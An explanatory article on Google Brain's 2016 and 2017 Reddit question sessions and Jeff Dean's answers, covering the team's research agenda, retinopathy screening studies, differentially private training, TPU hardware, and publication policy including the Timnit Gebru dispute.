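# The Google Brain team's Reddit question sessions of 2016 and 2017, and Jeff Dean's answers

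## The two sessions and the record they left

In August 2016 and in 2017, members of Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team, answered questions from the public on r/MachineLearning, a Reddit forum for machine learning researchers and practitioners. Jeff Dean, who led the team, wrote more replies in the 2016 session than any of his colleagues. In that session, people asked about the team's research plans, its dealings with DeepMind (the London AI company Google had bought in 2014), whether a newcomer to the field needs a doctorate, and whether AI might end in catastrophe.

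### Google Brain and Jeff Dean

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts those weights over many examples until the network's output comes close to the right answer. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

According to *TensorFlow* (2016), a paper by Google's engineers, the Brain project started in 2011 to explore very large neural networks, both for research and for use in Google's products. Jack Clark, who writes the AI newsletter Import AI, names the Stanford professor Andrew Ng as a founder. The team's first big piece of software, DistBelief, spread the work of training one network across many computers. More than 50 teams at Google and its sister companies used it to put neural networks into products, including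 Search, Translate, Photos and Maps. Google released its successor, TensorFlow, as open-source software. Dean was one of the *TensorFlow* paper's two corresponding authors.

Dean was a Google Senior Fellow who led the team and spoke for it publicly. *The Google Brain Team — Looking Back on 2016*, the annual review published in January 2017, carried his name "on behalf of the entire Google Brain Team" (Dean, 2017).

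Many of the people around Dean in those years later built competing companies, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces several of them. Ilya Sutskever left to co-found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, spent less than a year at Google Brain and moved to OpenAI in July 2016, a month before the first Reddit session. Chris Olah, who took part in that session, went to OpenAI in 2018 and then co-founded Anthropic. Google Brain also produced *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. *Pathways to AGI* calls the team the primary incubator, between 2013 and 2022, for the people who built the frontier models, the most advanced AI systems of their day. That is probably too strong, since DeepMind grew up separately, but the 2016 thread recorded an unusual group of people at an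 early stage.

Google Brain stopped being a separate team in April 2023. In *Google DeepMind*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told employees that Google was merging it with DeepMind into a unit led by Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Dean became Google's Chief Scientist, serving both the new unit and Google Research.

### The forum and the format

AMA stands for "Ask Me Anything". The guest opens a thread on Reddit with a short introduction, and anyone with an account can post a question beneath it. Readers vote questions and answers up or down, and by default the site shows those with the most votes first. The guest chooses which questions to answer. Other users can reply too, so a good answer may start a debate.

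Geoffrey Hinton's AMA on the same forum in November 2014 had already given researchers a reason to take the format seriously. Hinton, a Toronto professor who also worked part-time at Google, had done much to revive neural networks. According to *Geoff Hinton AMA*, an account on the data science news site KDnuggets, users asked him about technical details, the brain and how he chose research problems. Some of his answers would have been hard to publish in a journal. He thought there was "a small chance" that the brain's cortex learns by backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight in an artificial network should change. He also attacked max-pooling, a standard way of shrinking an image inside a network by keeping only the largest value in each patch. Max-pooling discards information about where things are, and Hinton called the fact that it works so well "a disaster". One user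 raised a recent interview in which Michael Jordan, a prominent machine learning researcher, had doubted that deep learning has much to do with neuroscience. Hinton agreed with Jordan about the hype but disagreed with him about deep learning's connection to the brain.

A beginner could ask a leading scientist a question, and specialists could read opinions that the scientist had not yet turned into papers. KDnuggets's review of 2016, which survives in TechFeed's *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, 2016*, similarly described the forum as a place for news, discussion and AMAs that served both veterans and beginners.

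### The 2016 session and its successor

The Google Brain team announced its session in advance and held it on Thursday, 11 August 2016. In *Issue 2* of his newsletter, Clark (2016) told readers on 8 August to expect it, along with a session by Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI on the question site Quora the same day. Search Engine Roundtable's *The Google Brain Team To Answer Questions On Machine Learning Tomorrow* (2016) reported that the thread was open for questions by 10 August. The team introduced itself there as research scientists and engineers whose mission was "to make intelligent machines, and to use them to improve people's lives". In September 2017, Dean (2017) wrote in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* that the team had first shared this mission about a year earlier, so the Reddit introduction was close to its first public appearance.

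Besides Dean, the people who answered questions or described their careers in the thread included Hinton, Olah, Dan Mané, senior research scientist Greg Corrado, visualisation researcher Martin Wattenberg, TensorFlow product manager Zak Stone, and Doug Eck, who worked on music and AI.

KDnuggets ranked the thread first among r/MachineLearning's posts of 2016, ahead of the victory of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Such lists ranked posts by votes, and a few hundred were enough to reach the top. The leading post in KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, September* (2016) had 602. The thread was therefore very popular with a fairly small and expert audience.

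The second session is much harder to date. *Meet a few of our machine learning makers* (Welch, 2017), a Google blog post of 8 November 2017, pointed readers to the team's "recent Reddit AMA" and, separately, to the one from 2016. The second session therefore took place in 2017, no later than 8 November. "Recent" suggests late summer or autumn, but Welch gave no day or month.

### One reader's count

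Someone with a background in design and architecture studied the 2016 thread for *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA*, using a script to download the comments, a language-processing toolkit to analyse the words and a plotting library to draw the charts. They had to gather details of the team's education by hand. Dean was the most responsive member of the team. Of the team members, 78% had a doctorate, 34% a master's degree and 95% a bachelor's degree. Around 40 questions, about 5% of the total, were about education for a career in machine learning.

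If 40 questions are 5% of the total, the total is 40 ÷ 0.05, or 800. Both figures are rounded, however. Even if 40 is exact, a percentage between 4.5 and 5.5 gives a total between about 730 and 890. It is also unclear what the reader counted as a question, since a single Reddit comment may contain three questions or none. The total can therefore be estimated only as several hundred, probably about 800.

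The reader did not say how many people the degree figures describe. By the reader's account, Olah was the exception who had not finished a degree. If he was the only one, the percentages fit a group of 23 people, with the decimals dropped: 18 with doctorates (78.3%), 8 with master's degrees (34.8%) and 22 with bachelor's degrees (95.7%). This reconstruction could be wrong, but 23 is a plausible number of participants for a Reddit session. It is too small for the whole team, which by Dean's later figures had 27 trainees in the first year of its Brain Residency alone. The 78% most likely describes the people who took part and mentioned their education. It is not known whether the rest of Google Brain had similar qualifications.

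One also can't learn much about the content of the replies from a tally. Dean could have come first with one-line answers or long ones, and he could have skipped every awkward question. Checking for skipped questions would require comparing the unanswered questions with the answered ones, which the reader did not attempt.

The 40 or so education questions, which asked how to get into the field, had about one upvote each. Reddit automatically gives every comment one point on its author's behalf, so a score of one means that other readers' votes added nothing on balance. Hardly anyone else on the forum upvoted these questions.

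### The answer the forum liked best

The most upvoted answer, which had little to do with Google, was to a question about how dropout was conceived and whether there had been an "aha" moment. The reader reproduced the reply in full without naming its author, who was evidently Hinton. The writer mentions hearing a talk at Toronto and working out the method with his graduate students, and Business Insider India's *You don't need to have a computer science degree from Stanford* (2016) lists Hinton among the team members whose careers came up in the thread.

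Dropout reduces overfitting, which happens when a network learns the quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. For each training example, the method switches off a new random selection of neurons, often half of those in a layer, and trains only the rest. A neuron therefore cannot rely on particular other neurons being active and has to learn something useful in many combinations. After training, all the neurons are active, with their weights scaled down to compensate for the larger number.

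Hinton wrote that there had been three such moments. In about 2004, Radford Neal suggested to him that the brain might be so big because it was learning a large ensemble of models whose predictions are combined. Hinton thought this would be wasteful because each model would have to learn the same features separately. He then realized that the models could be different subsets of the same neurons. A network of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons, and they all share the same weights.

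The second came at his bank. The tellers kept changing, and Hinton worked out that defrauding the bank would take cooperation between employees, which moving them around would disrupt. He thought removing neurons at random might prevent "conspiracies" among them in the same way. He tried the idea in 2004, rather sloppily by his own account, and it did no better than the older remedy of keeping the weights small. He forgot about it. In 2011 he heard the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou argue that the point of sexual reproduction is to break up complex co-adaptations. Hinton recognised his own idea and went back to it with his students, and this time it worked very well. By April 2017 the paper on dropout topped a KDnuggets list of the most-cited machine learning papers since 2014.

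The forum likely voted for this answer because it gives the history of a tool that many readers used, told by the man who thought of it. It also includes a failed experiment that a published paper would probably have left out.

### What the press kept

The main press reports were written for other readers, and none mentioned the dropout answer. Bhuiyan's *The Head of Google's Brain Team Is More Worried About Lack of Diversity* (2016), in the technology site Recode, focused on Dean's dismissal of an "AI apocalypse". Business Insider highlighted how many of the team had come from outside computer science. Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA* covered DeepMind, quantum computing, medicine and privacy. The fullest report, the Australian Computer Society's *Why AI Needs Diversity* (19 August 2016), quotes Dean and Corrado on about half a dozen subjects.

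This account of Dean's answers relies on such reports, so it rests on a handful of passages from a thread of perhaps 800 questions. The wording of those passages is fairly reliable. Bhuiyan and ACS print the same two sentences of Dean's about the Brain Residency, and ACS also has answers that Bhuiyan left out, so it did not simply copy her. Tom's Hardware is weaker evidence because its writer paraphrased throughout, seldom identified who had said what, and mixed in his own opinions about what Google ought to do.

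Two editors ran articles about Dean and diversity because they thought the subject would interest their readers, so the articles don't show that it took up much of his time on 11 August. Voting had already raised some questions above others before any journalist arrived, because people read a long thread from the top and tend to vote on what they see there. The guests were therefore more likely to notice questions that were posted early or appealed to the forum's tastes.

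The guests then chose which questions to answer. Search Engine Roundtable warned its readers that the listed Googlers "may or may not respond", and these were employees writing in public about their employer. Sometimes they were explicit about what they would not discuss. When asked how much Google was spending on the team, Dean replied that it did not reveal specifics about its budget. Unanswered questions are harder to interpret, because Dean may have avoided them or may not have read far enough down the page to see them. Likewise, a topic's absence from the press reports is poor evidence that he had nothing to say about it.

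The second session, in 2017, seems to have drawn almost no press coverage, and no published report of an individual answer has turned up. Dean described the team's approach to research in a blog post on 13 September that year, covering publication, interns and researchers' freedom to set their own agendas. Forum users might well have asked about these subjects, but the post never mentions Reddit, and Dean wrote it for Google's blog, where he chose the subjects himself and strangers couldn't ask follow-up questions.

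## What the team chose to research, and the hardware behind it

According to the ACS magazine Information Age, Dean said in 2016 that the team's researchers tended to pick areas with "significant open research problems", where solving some of them would make much more intelligent systems possible. The team divided many of its efforts into "moonshot" themes, meaning very ambitious goals. It did other research with Google's product teams, and some out of curiosity. Because residents and interns visited all year round, it also explored topics that excited the wider field.

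This describes a tendency more than a rule, since individual researchers had wide freedom to set their own agendas. It also excludes very little, because most interesting problems in machine learning were open in 2016 and someone could argue that solving almost any of them would make systems more intelligent.

The team's curiosity-driven research and its product work overlapped. In late 2014 three Brain researchers published a method for turning one sequence of words into another, and showed that it could translate. The team spent 2015 trying the same method on image captions, sentence parsing and geometry problems. In 2016 it worked with the Google Translate team to replace the product's old translation algorithms entirely. Dean reported in his January 2017 review that the new system narrowed the gap between the old one and human translation by up to 85% for some language pairs. That figure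 is the best case, and Dean was reporting on his own team, but the method did go from published research to a product in about two years.

### The long-document moonshot

Dean's example of a moonshot was a learning algorithm that could "truly understand" long texts, summarise them and answer questions about them, including collections of hundreds of documents. The team had no particular product in mind. In October 2017, he described something similar in an interview on Gigaom's podcast *Voices in AI*. He said learning about a new topic might take him nine or ten hours of searching and reading. He wanted to ask a system for all the papers on reinforcement learning for robots (training them by trial and reward) and get a summary in twenty seconds.

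Current models can do much of this. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched a test that requires models to combine information from company reports, legal documents or government consultations. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 69.3%. On the current version, *AA-LCR v1.1*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%. The firm revised the test between these results, so they show only approximately how much models improved.

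Each of those questions comes with a text of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The upper limit is roughly 75,000 English words, or one fairly long book. Dean was asking for more than that, since 300 papers of 8,000 words each would come to 2.4 million words, about 32 times as much.

Models do much worse when the evidence is scattered. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* uses long, fragmented medical records like those insurance reviewers read, and the best pass rate is 43.9%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. For *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of workplace documents, graduate researchers answered 40 questions using only a text editor and its search function. They got 33 right (82.5%), while the strongest model got 24 (60.0%). The researchers had no professional training in the subjects, so their lead came from navigating the files and reconciling their contents.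 Forty questions is a small sample, and newer models have come out since June. But *XL-DocBench* (2026), with documents of up to 2,303 pages, also found in August that systems struggled when an answer depended on many pages.

One reason is the amount of computation needed for attention, the operation by which a Transformer compares each token with the others. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Dean discussed this in a 2026 interview with the YouTube channel Two Minute Papers. According to Summify's automatic summary, *What Happens After A 1,000,000x AI Compute Leap?*, one approach is to search a huge collection first and give the model only the most relevant parts. The answer then depends on whether the search found the right pages. So the moonshot has largely succeeded for a single book but only partly for a large archive.

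### Learning from fewer examples

Information Age also reported two answers from Greg Corrado, who said that learning algorithms needed "vastly more examples" than people did to learn the same task. He considered learning more from less data a very exciting research area. He said the amount of data needed depends heavily on the task. Recognising handwritten digits takes far less than recognising dog breeds, which takes less than summarising a film's plot from watching it. He thought people could already find enough data for many tasks.

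Dean said the team's robotic arms tried to grasp objects about 800,000 times while learning hand-eye coordination. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images for only ten digits.

In the Gigaom interview, Dean proposed "learning to learn" as a remedy. Engineers usually built a separate system for each task, with an expert choosing the approach. He wanted one system that could do a hundred thousand things and use that experience to learn the next one quickly, without an expert. Large language models have moved some way towards this, since they can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. But they first have to be trained on enormous amounts of text, so Corrado's comparison with people still holds for training.

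By 2026 the worry had shifted to developers running out of text. Dean disagreed, according to digifella's *Jeff Dean on AI's Future* (2026), another machine-made summary of the Two Minute Papers interview. He pointed to unused video, data that models generate themselves, and algorithms that learn more from each example. Corrado had asked for research on such algorithms ten years earlier.

### Medicine and the retina study

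In his other answer, Corrado said he was personally convinced that improving the "availability and accuracy of medical care" was the single greatest opportunity for applied machine learning. As evidence, he mentioned "great results" on diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness, but doctors can usually prevent this by catching the disease early.

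Readers of the thread could not check those results until Gulshan, Peng and colleagues published *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* on 29 November 2016. They thanked Dean and Corrado for technical advice. They had collected 128,175 photographs of retinas from the US screening network EyePACS and three Indian eye hospitals. A panel of 54 US ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each image three to seven times. The researchers started with a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, then trained it further on the retinal images. They averaged the outputs of ten such networks.

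For the test they used 9,963 new EyePACS images and 1,748 from three French hospitals. Seven or eight board-certified ophthalmologists graded each image, and their majority decision counted as the correct answer. The algorithm gives each image a number between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the threshold above which a patient should see a specialist. The results are measured by sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that the algorithm flags, and specificity, the share of the other eyes that it correctly leaves unflagged.

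| Threshold | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set for few false alarms | EyePACS | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Set for few false alarms | French hospitals | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Set for few missed cases | EyePACS | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Set for few missed cases | French hospitals | 96.1% | 93.9% |

The choice of threshold trades missed disease against false alarms. Ophthalmologists could fully grade 8,788 of the EyePACS images, and 683 of those showed disease that needed a referral. With the threshold set for few false alarms, the algorithm caught 617 of them, missed 66 and flagged 150 images that didn't need one. A more sensitive setting would miss about 17 but wrongly flag about 535. A screening programme with enough specialists to see the extra patients would usually prefer the more sensitive setting.

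Gulshan and colleagues also retrained the algorithm on smaller samples, which bears on Corrado's point about data. Accuracy stopped improving at around 60,000 images. They thought images from new clinics might still help, so by then variety probably mattered more than quantity.

The project is a somewhat awkward fit with Dean's account of how to choose research. The network design already existed, and much of the work was collecting expert grades and testing carefully. Its main value was to patients, and it did little to make AI systems in general more intelligent.

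### What happened in clinics

The headline accuracy figures exclude 1,158 EyePACS images, about 12%, because the ophthalmologists could not fully grade them, but a clinic can't exclude those patients.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The nurses had been sending photographs to specialists elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer. Google's system could in principle return a result within ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, which some nurses thought was unnecessary. Slow internet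 connections also delayed screening, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours.

Google then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records, instead of the patient being referred automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The algorithm remained accurate in clinical use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) compared it with retina specialists on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and its specificity was almost identical to theirs.

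The largest follow-up comes from southern India, where the system had screened more than 600,000 patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues, including Corrado, checked a random sample of 4,537 in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025). For severe disease, they found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. The system rated four severe cases as moderate, but those patients still got referrals. The sample included only images on which three expert graders could agree, which may have removed some of the hardest ones.

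Ungradable images remained a problem. The system could not grade 20.9% of the photographs for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for the experts, and its rate rose to 32.5% among patients over 60. Brant and colleagues also noted that American doctors rarely used such tools. A database covering 107 million US patients contained only 3,440 billing records for AI retinopathy screening between 2019 and 2023, across all approved products.

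Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that Google and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia had provided more than a million screenings by March 2026. In his 2017 review, Dean had estimated that more than 400 million people were at risk. A million screenings would give at most one in 400 of them a single check, and guidelines generally recommend one every year. Corrado hoped for both accuracy and availability, but availability has come much more slowly. These studies measured whether the system detected disease, not how many people kept their sight as a result.

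Dean may have changed his mind about some of this. The Two Minute Papers interview has a 70-second chapter titled "The One Thing Jeff Dean Got Wrong (Healthcare AI)", but neither digifella nor Summify includes what he said there. He may have meant that he expected hospitals to adopt AI faster, which would fit the figures above, but the title alone isn't enough to tell. In August 2026, shortly after leaving Google, he still named healthcare among AI's great benefits, according to Fore (2026), *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick is not to master*.

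### Training without exposing anyone's data

Medical projects need patients' records, and a neural network can reveal details of its training data. In the 2016 session, one team member said he would next work on combining deep learning with differential privacy, according to Tom's Hardware, which did not name him. Researchers at Google had circulated a method for doing this a month earlier.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. Take two datasets, d and d′, that differ in a single record, and a training procedure M that involves some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

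Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

With a small ε, the two datasets lead to any given result with nearly equal probability, so an attacker who sees the trained network learns little about whether a particular record was in the data. The δ allows for a very small chance that this guarantee fails. Ignoring δ, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.65 at ε = 0.5, about 7.4 at ε = 2, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

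Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, achieved this by changing the training loop. Training normally uses a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to adjust the weights, and averages it over a group of examples. Their method computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, scaling it down to length C if it is longer than that limit. With C = 4, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to 4, while one of length 3 stays as it is. This limits how far any single example can move the weights. The method then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C, enough to blur the contribution of any one example. Finally, it divides the result by the size of the group and adjusts the weights.

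Every step reveals a little more about the data, so the method also keeps a running total of the privacy loss, and training can stop when the total reaches a preset limit. Abadi and colleagues' main theoretical advance was a more exact way of adding up these losses. In one example, they took 10,000 training steps, each on about 1% of the data. Their analysis guaranteed ε = 1.26, compared with 9.34 under the best earlier analysis of the same training and noise. By the definition above, this lowered the bound on one record's influence from a factor of about 11,000 to about 3.5.

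Privacy reduced accuracy. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network reached 98.3%, while private ones reached 97%, 95% and 90% as the guarantee tightened from ε = 8 to 2 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the comparable ordinary network scored about 80%, and the private versions scored 73%, 70% and 67% at ε = 8, 4 and 2. Abadi and colleagues described the loss as modest, which is fair for the digits at the weaker privacy settings but less convincing for the photographs, where even the weakest guarantee lowered accuracy by about seven points.

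Such techniques give a statistical guarantee of privacy, and its strength depends on the ε that the developer picks. Tom's Hardware overstated this when it suggested that Google could use them to "cryptographically guarantee" that each person's data stayed private. Researchers are still refining the techniques. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) makes the clipping limit adaptive, whereas Abadi's team kept it constant in its experiments.

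### Working with DeepMind

Many people in the thread wanted to know why Google had two AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind. According to Tom's Hardware's paraphrase of the answers, the groups were friendly but mostly worked apart, one in California and the other in Britain. A Brain intern had helped shape the part of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. Brain members had also visited DeepMind around the time of a switch from Torch, an older deep learning framework, to TensorFlow. The article attributes the switch to Google, but it was probably DeepMind that switched, since Dean listed it among TensorFlow's adopters.

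The two groups met regularly about healthcare. Tom's Hardware went further and wrote that they were working together on diabetic retinopathy, but the author list of Gulshan and colleagues' paper includes people from Google, its sister company Verily, universities and eye hospitals, and nobody from DeepMind. Corrado had said only that medical work was going on "both in Brain and at DeepMind", which could easily mean separate projects. So in 2016, cooperation seems to have meant shared tools, visits and an occasional borrowed researcher. Brain had even less to do with Google's quantum computing lab, because their work was so different.

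### The chips

DeepMind and Brain also shared hardware. AlphaGo used Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a custom chip, in its March 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Google also used the chip for search ranking and translation. Dean wrote that his team had given the chip's designers specifications and high-level goals. He credited the TPU with an "order of magnitude improvement" on machine learning work, but didn't say what he was comparing it with.

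The team discussed hardware in the 2016 session, but the press reports give no detail. Dean explained his reasoning a year later in the Gigaom interview. Neural networks mostly do linear algebra. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs, for example, needs a million multiplications and about as many additions. Networks also tolerate rough arithmetic, with far fewer than the six or seven digits of precision that other programs may need. Lower precision allows simpler multipliers, which use less space and power, so a designer can fit many more of them on a chip.

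Dean himself raised the objection that a specialised chip might speed up only a small part of what people want a computer to do. He replied that speech recognition, translation, vision, medicine and robotics could all use the same basic operations, so one kind of chip could serve very different purposes. He discussed the subject for an audience of chip designers in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019).

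Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google published the first TPU's design in 2017, and Google's engineers presented it that August in a conference talk, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). The chip had 65,536 units, each of which could do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and it ran at 700 million cycles a second. Its peak speed was therefore

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations a second.

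The units worked on 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values and so give between two and three decimal digits of precision. The chip reached its peak speed only when every unit was busy on every cycle, and it ran more slowly when it had to wait for weights from memory.

Dean's case for low precision has held up well. By 2026, according to digifella, developers were running models with 4-bit numbers, which have 16 possible values, and considering 2-bit ones. About 90% of machine learning computation in data centres now goes into running trained models, and the rest into training them. Summify names two current Google chips, the TPU 8i and 8T, whose letters presumably stand for inference (running a model) and training. If so, Google still uses the same chips across many applications, as Dean argued, but has found it worthwhile to have separate chips for inference and training.

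Specialising hardware also carries the risk that researchers' needs will change. A February 2026 interview with Dean on the podcast Latent Space covered the need to predict machine learning workloads two to six years ahead when designing a TPU. Google designed the first TPU before its researchers invented the Transformer, but the choice to specialise in matrix multiplication remained useful because Transformers also spend most of their time on it.

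## Publication and hiring

For an AI team, "openness" can mean publishing papers, releasing code, sharing data or trained models, or disclosing how much money and computing power the work takes. In 2016 and 2017, Google Brain published papers and released code freely, shared data and models more selectively, and kept its budget secret.

### What the team shared

In its review of 2017, Google counted 140 papers by the team that year, including more than 60 at ICLR, ICML and NIPS, the main machine learning conferences. The team described open publication as "critical to a healthy exchange of ideas" on its Google Research page, *Google Brain Team*.

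TensorFlow was the big step in sharing code. Dean and Rajat Monga announced its release in *TensorFlow*, a blog post of 9 November 2015. Its predecessor, DistBelief, depended so heavily on Google's internal infrastructure that it was nearly impossible for researchers to share code outside the company. TensorFlow could run elsewhere, and its Apache 2.0 licence let anyone use it. Dean and Monga also committed the research team to sharing TensorFlow versions of its published ideas. Google argued in its other announcement, also called *TensorFlow*, that people would exchange ideas faster through working code than through papers alone. That is plausible, because a paper leaves out many small decisions that another researcher needs to know to repeat an experiment.

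Dean still thought well of the release when he spoke at Stanford in August 2026. According to Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), he thought it had given researchers common tools and made results easier to reproduce. He also named two mistakes. TensorFlow originally made programmers describe a whole calculation before running any of it, and he wished the team had switched sooner to running each step immediately. The team had also created a folder called "contrib", which filled with so many features that it confused developers.

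Dean and Monga were more cautious about releasing trained models than code. They planned to release one complete image-recognition model, but made no general promise as they had for code. A trained model is often more useful than the code because its user can skip the expensive training. Data from patients or users of Google's products was even harder to release.

The team disclosed least about its resources. Information Age reported that Dean refused to discuss the budget in the 2016 session. Such a refusal is ordinary for a company, but cost matters when judging research, because a reader who doesn't know how many experiments a team ran can't tell how much of a result came from a good idea and how much from trying hundreds of variations.

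Colin Raffel, who spent a year at Brain as a trainee, wrote in a 2017 blog post that he had done his doctorate using a single GPU, the graphics chip on which most researchers trained networks. At Brain, he said, he could easily run experiments on dozens or even hundreds. A university laboratory could therefore download TensorFlow for free and still be unable to repeat the team's larger experiments.

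### Freedom to choose a subject

Dean's blog post of September 2017 is the fullest statement of policy from around the time of the second Reddit session. He defended researchers' freedom to set their own agendas, arguing that the biggest problems in machine learning needed the broadest exploration of new ideas. The team had published hundreds of papers, and conferences accepted its submissions at well above their average rates. A third of its 2017 papers had at least one author from another institution, and about a quarter had an intern as an author, usually the main one.

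The shares of outside authors and interns are better evidence of openness than the number of papers. Co-authors learn how the work was done, including what failed, and many take that knowledge back to a university. But none of these figures shows how many papers Google delayed or stopped.

Researchers also need computers to pursue their own ideas. *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, covers how Brain shared them out. Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, said that everyone had one credit for computing chips and that people could pool their credits. He contrasted this with Gemini, Google's current family of models, where leaders mostly decide who gets chips. That system tempts researchers to insist that their projects are going well, so fewer of them abandon a bad idea. But it also encourages people to work together and makes it less likely that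 five groups will build the same thing. Raffel saw such duplication in 2017, when some of his colleagues were developing a model very similar to his.

### Whether to publish

Openness also helped Brain recruit. Raffel had planned to take a university post after his year there but stayed, partly because he could share his results freely. Apart from teaching, he saw no difference between what Brain expected of him and what a university would. A company that wants academic researchers has to compete with universities on this freedom, although Raffel is only one case and he also liked Brain's computers.

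Publication also lets outsiders check a company's claims. Unless a company publishes how it tested a model, for example, the public has to take its word that the tests were adequate. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model and how its developer tested it. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model and that a card was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published one a week later.

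The main commercial argument against publishing is that competitors benefit. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the Transformer, which Google had published. When Patel asked whether Google should have kept the design to itself, Shazeer said the company had probably needed to see others succeed before it understood the size of the opportunity. He also expected AI to create so much wealth that one company could gain without another losing.

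When Shazeer spoke, Gemini led a popular ranking of chatbots, which made it easier to be generous. By August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Secrecy also has limits, because researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026.

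Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued against open-sourcing because of the risk of misuse. In a 2023 interview quoted in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he said that artificial general intelligence would be so powerful that open-sourcing it "just does not make sense". His argument is strongest for trained models, because anyone who obtains one can run it immediately, while someone with only a paper still needs data, skilled engineers and a lot of money. It isn't a reason to withhold a paper about a model's faults, unless the paper would help someone exploit them.

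### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Dean's 2017 post did not mention that researchers needed Google's approval to submit a paper. The process became notorious in December 2020, when Google parted ways with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team. Gebru was well known for a 2018 study that found facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time.

Her new paper was about the ethics of large language models. She wrote it with four other Google scientists and a University of Washington researcher (Fortune, 2020). According to a press account reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, the paper discussed the energy used in training and the difficulty of documenting biases in huge datasets. It mentioned Google's model BERT more than a dozen times but also covered OpenAI's GPT-3. One academic who read it found it "middle of the road".

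Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed emails from Gebru and Dean. Dean told staff that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared this paper only a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. Reviewers then decided it did not meet Google's standard. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research on making them more efficient, and raised the problem of bias without covering recent work on reducing it.

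Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months the policy staff only asked her for updates. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager ordered her to retract it within about a week. Her manager was allowed to read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but not to tell her who had written them. She replied in detail and asked what she could change, but said that Google ignored her.

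Both accounts of the timing could be true, because telling colleagues about a planned paper is different from giving reviewers a finished draft. Dean's objections to the content are less convincing as grounds for withdrawal. Authors often add missing research to papers, and Dean did not explain in his email why Gebru and her colleagues couldn't do so.

Dean and Gebru also disagreed about how she left. Dean wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted in the review. He said she would leave and "work on an end date" if Google refused, and that Google accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reported that the message ending her employment also criticised an email she had sent colleagues the previous night as inconsistent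 with what Google expected of a manager. In that email she had urged them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results. By Dean's account, Gebru had proposed to arrange a leaving date. Google ended her employment without arranging one and complained about a separate email, which looks more like a dismissal than a resignation.

Google finished an internal investigation in February 2021, and Dean set out a plan to clarify how it approved papers, according to NDTV. The plan supports Gebru's complaint about the process but does not settle whether the paper was good enough. The dispute also showed a limit to the freedom Dean had described in 2017. Researchers could choose a subject, but managers, in this case including Dean, could stop them from publishing their findings.

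### Publication after ChatGPT

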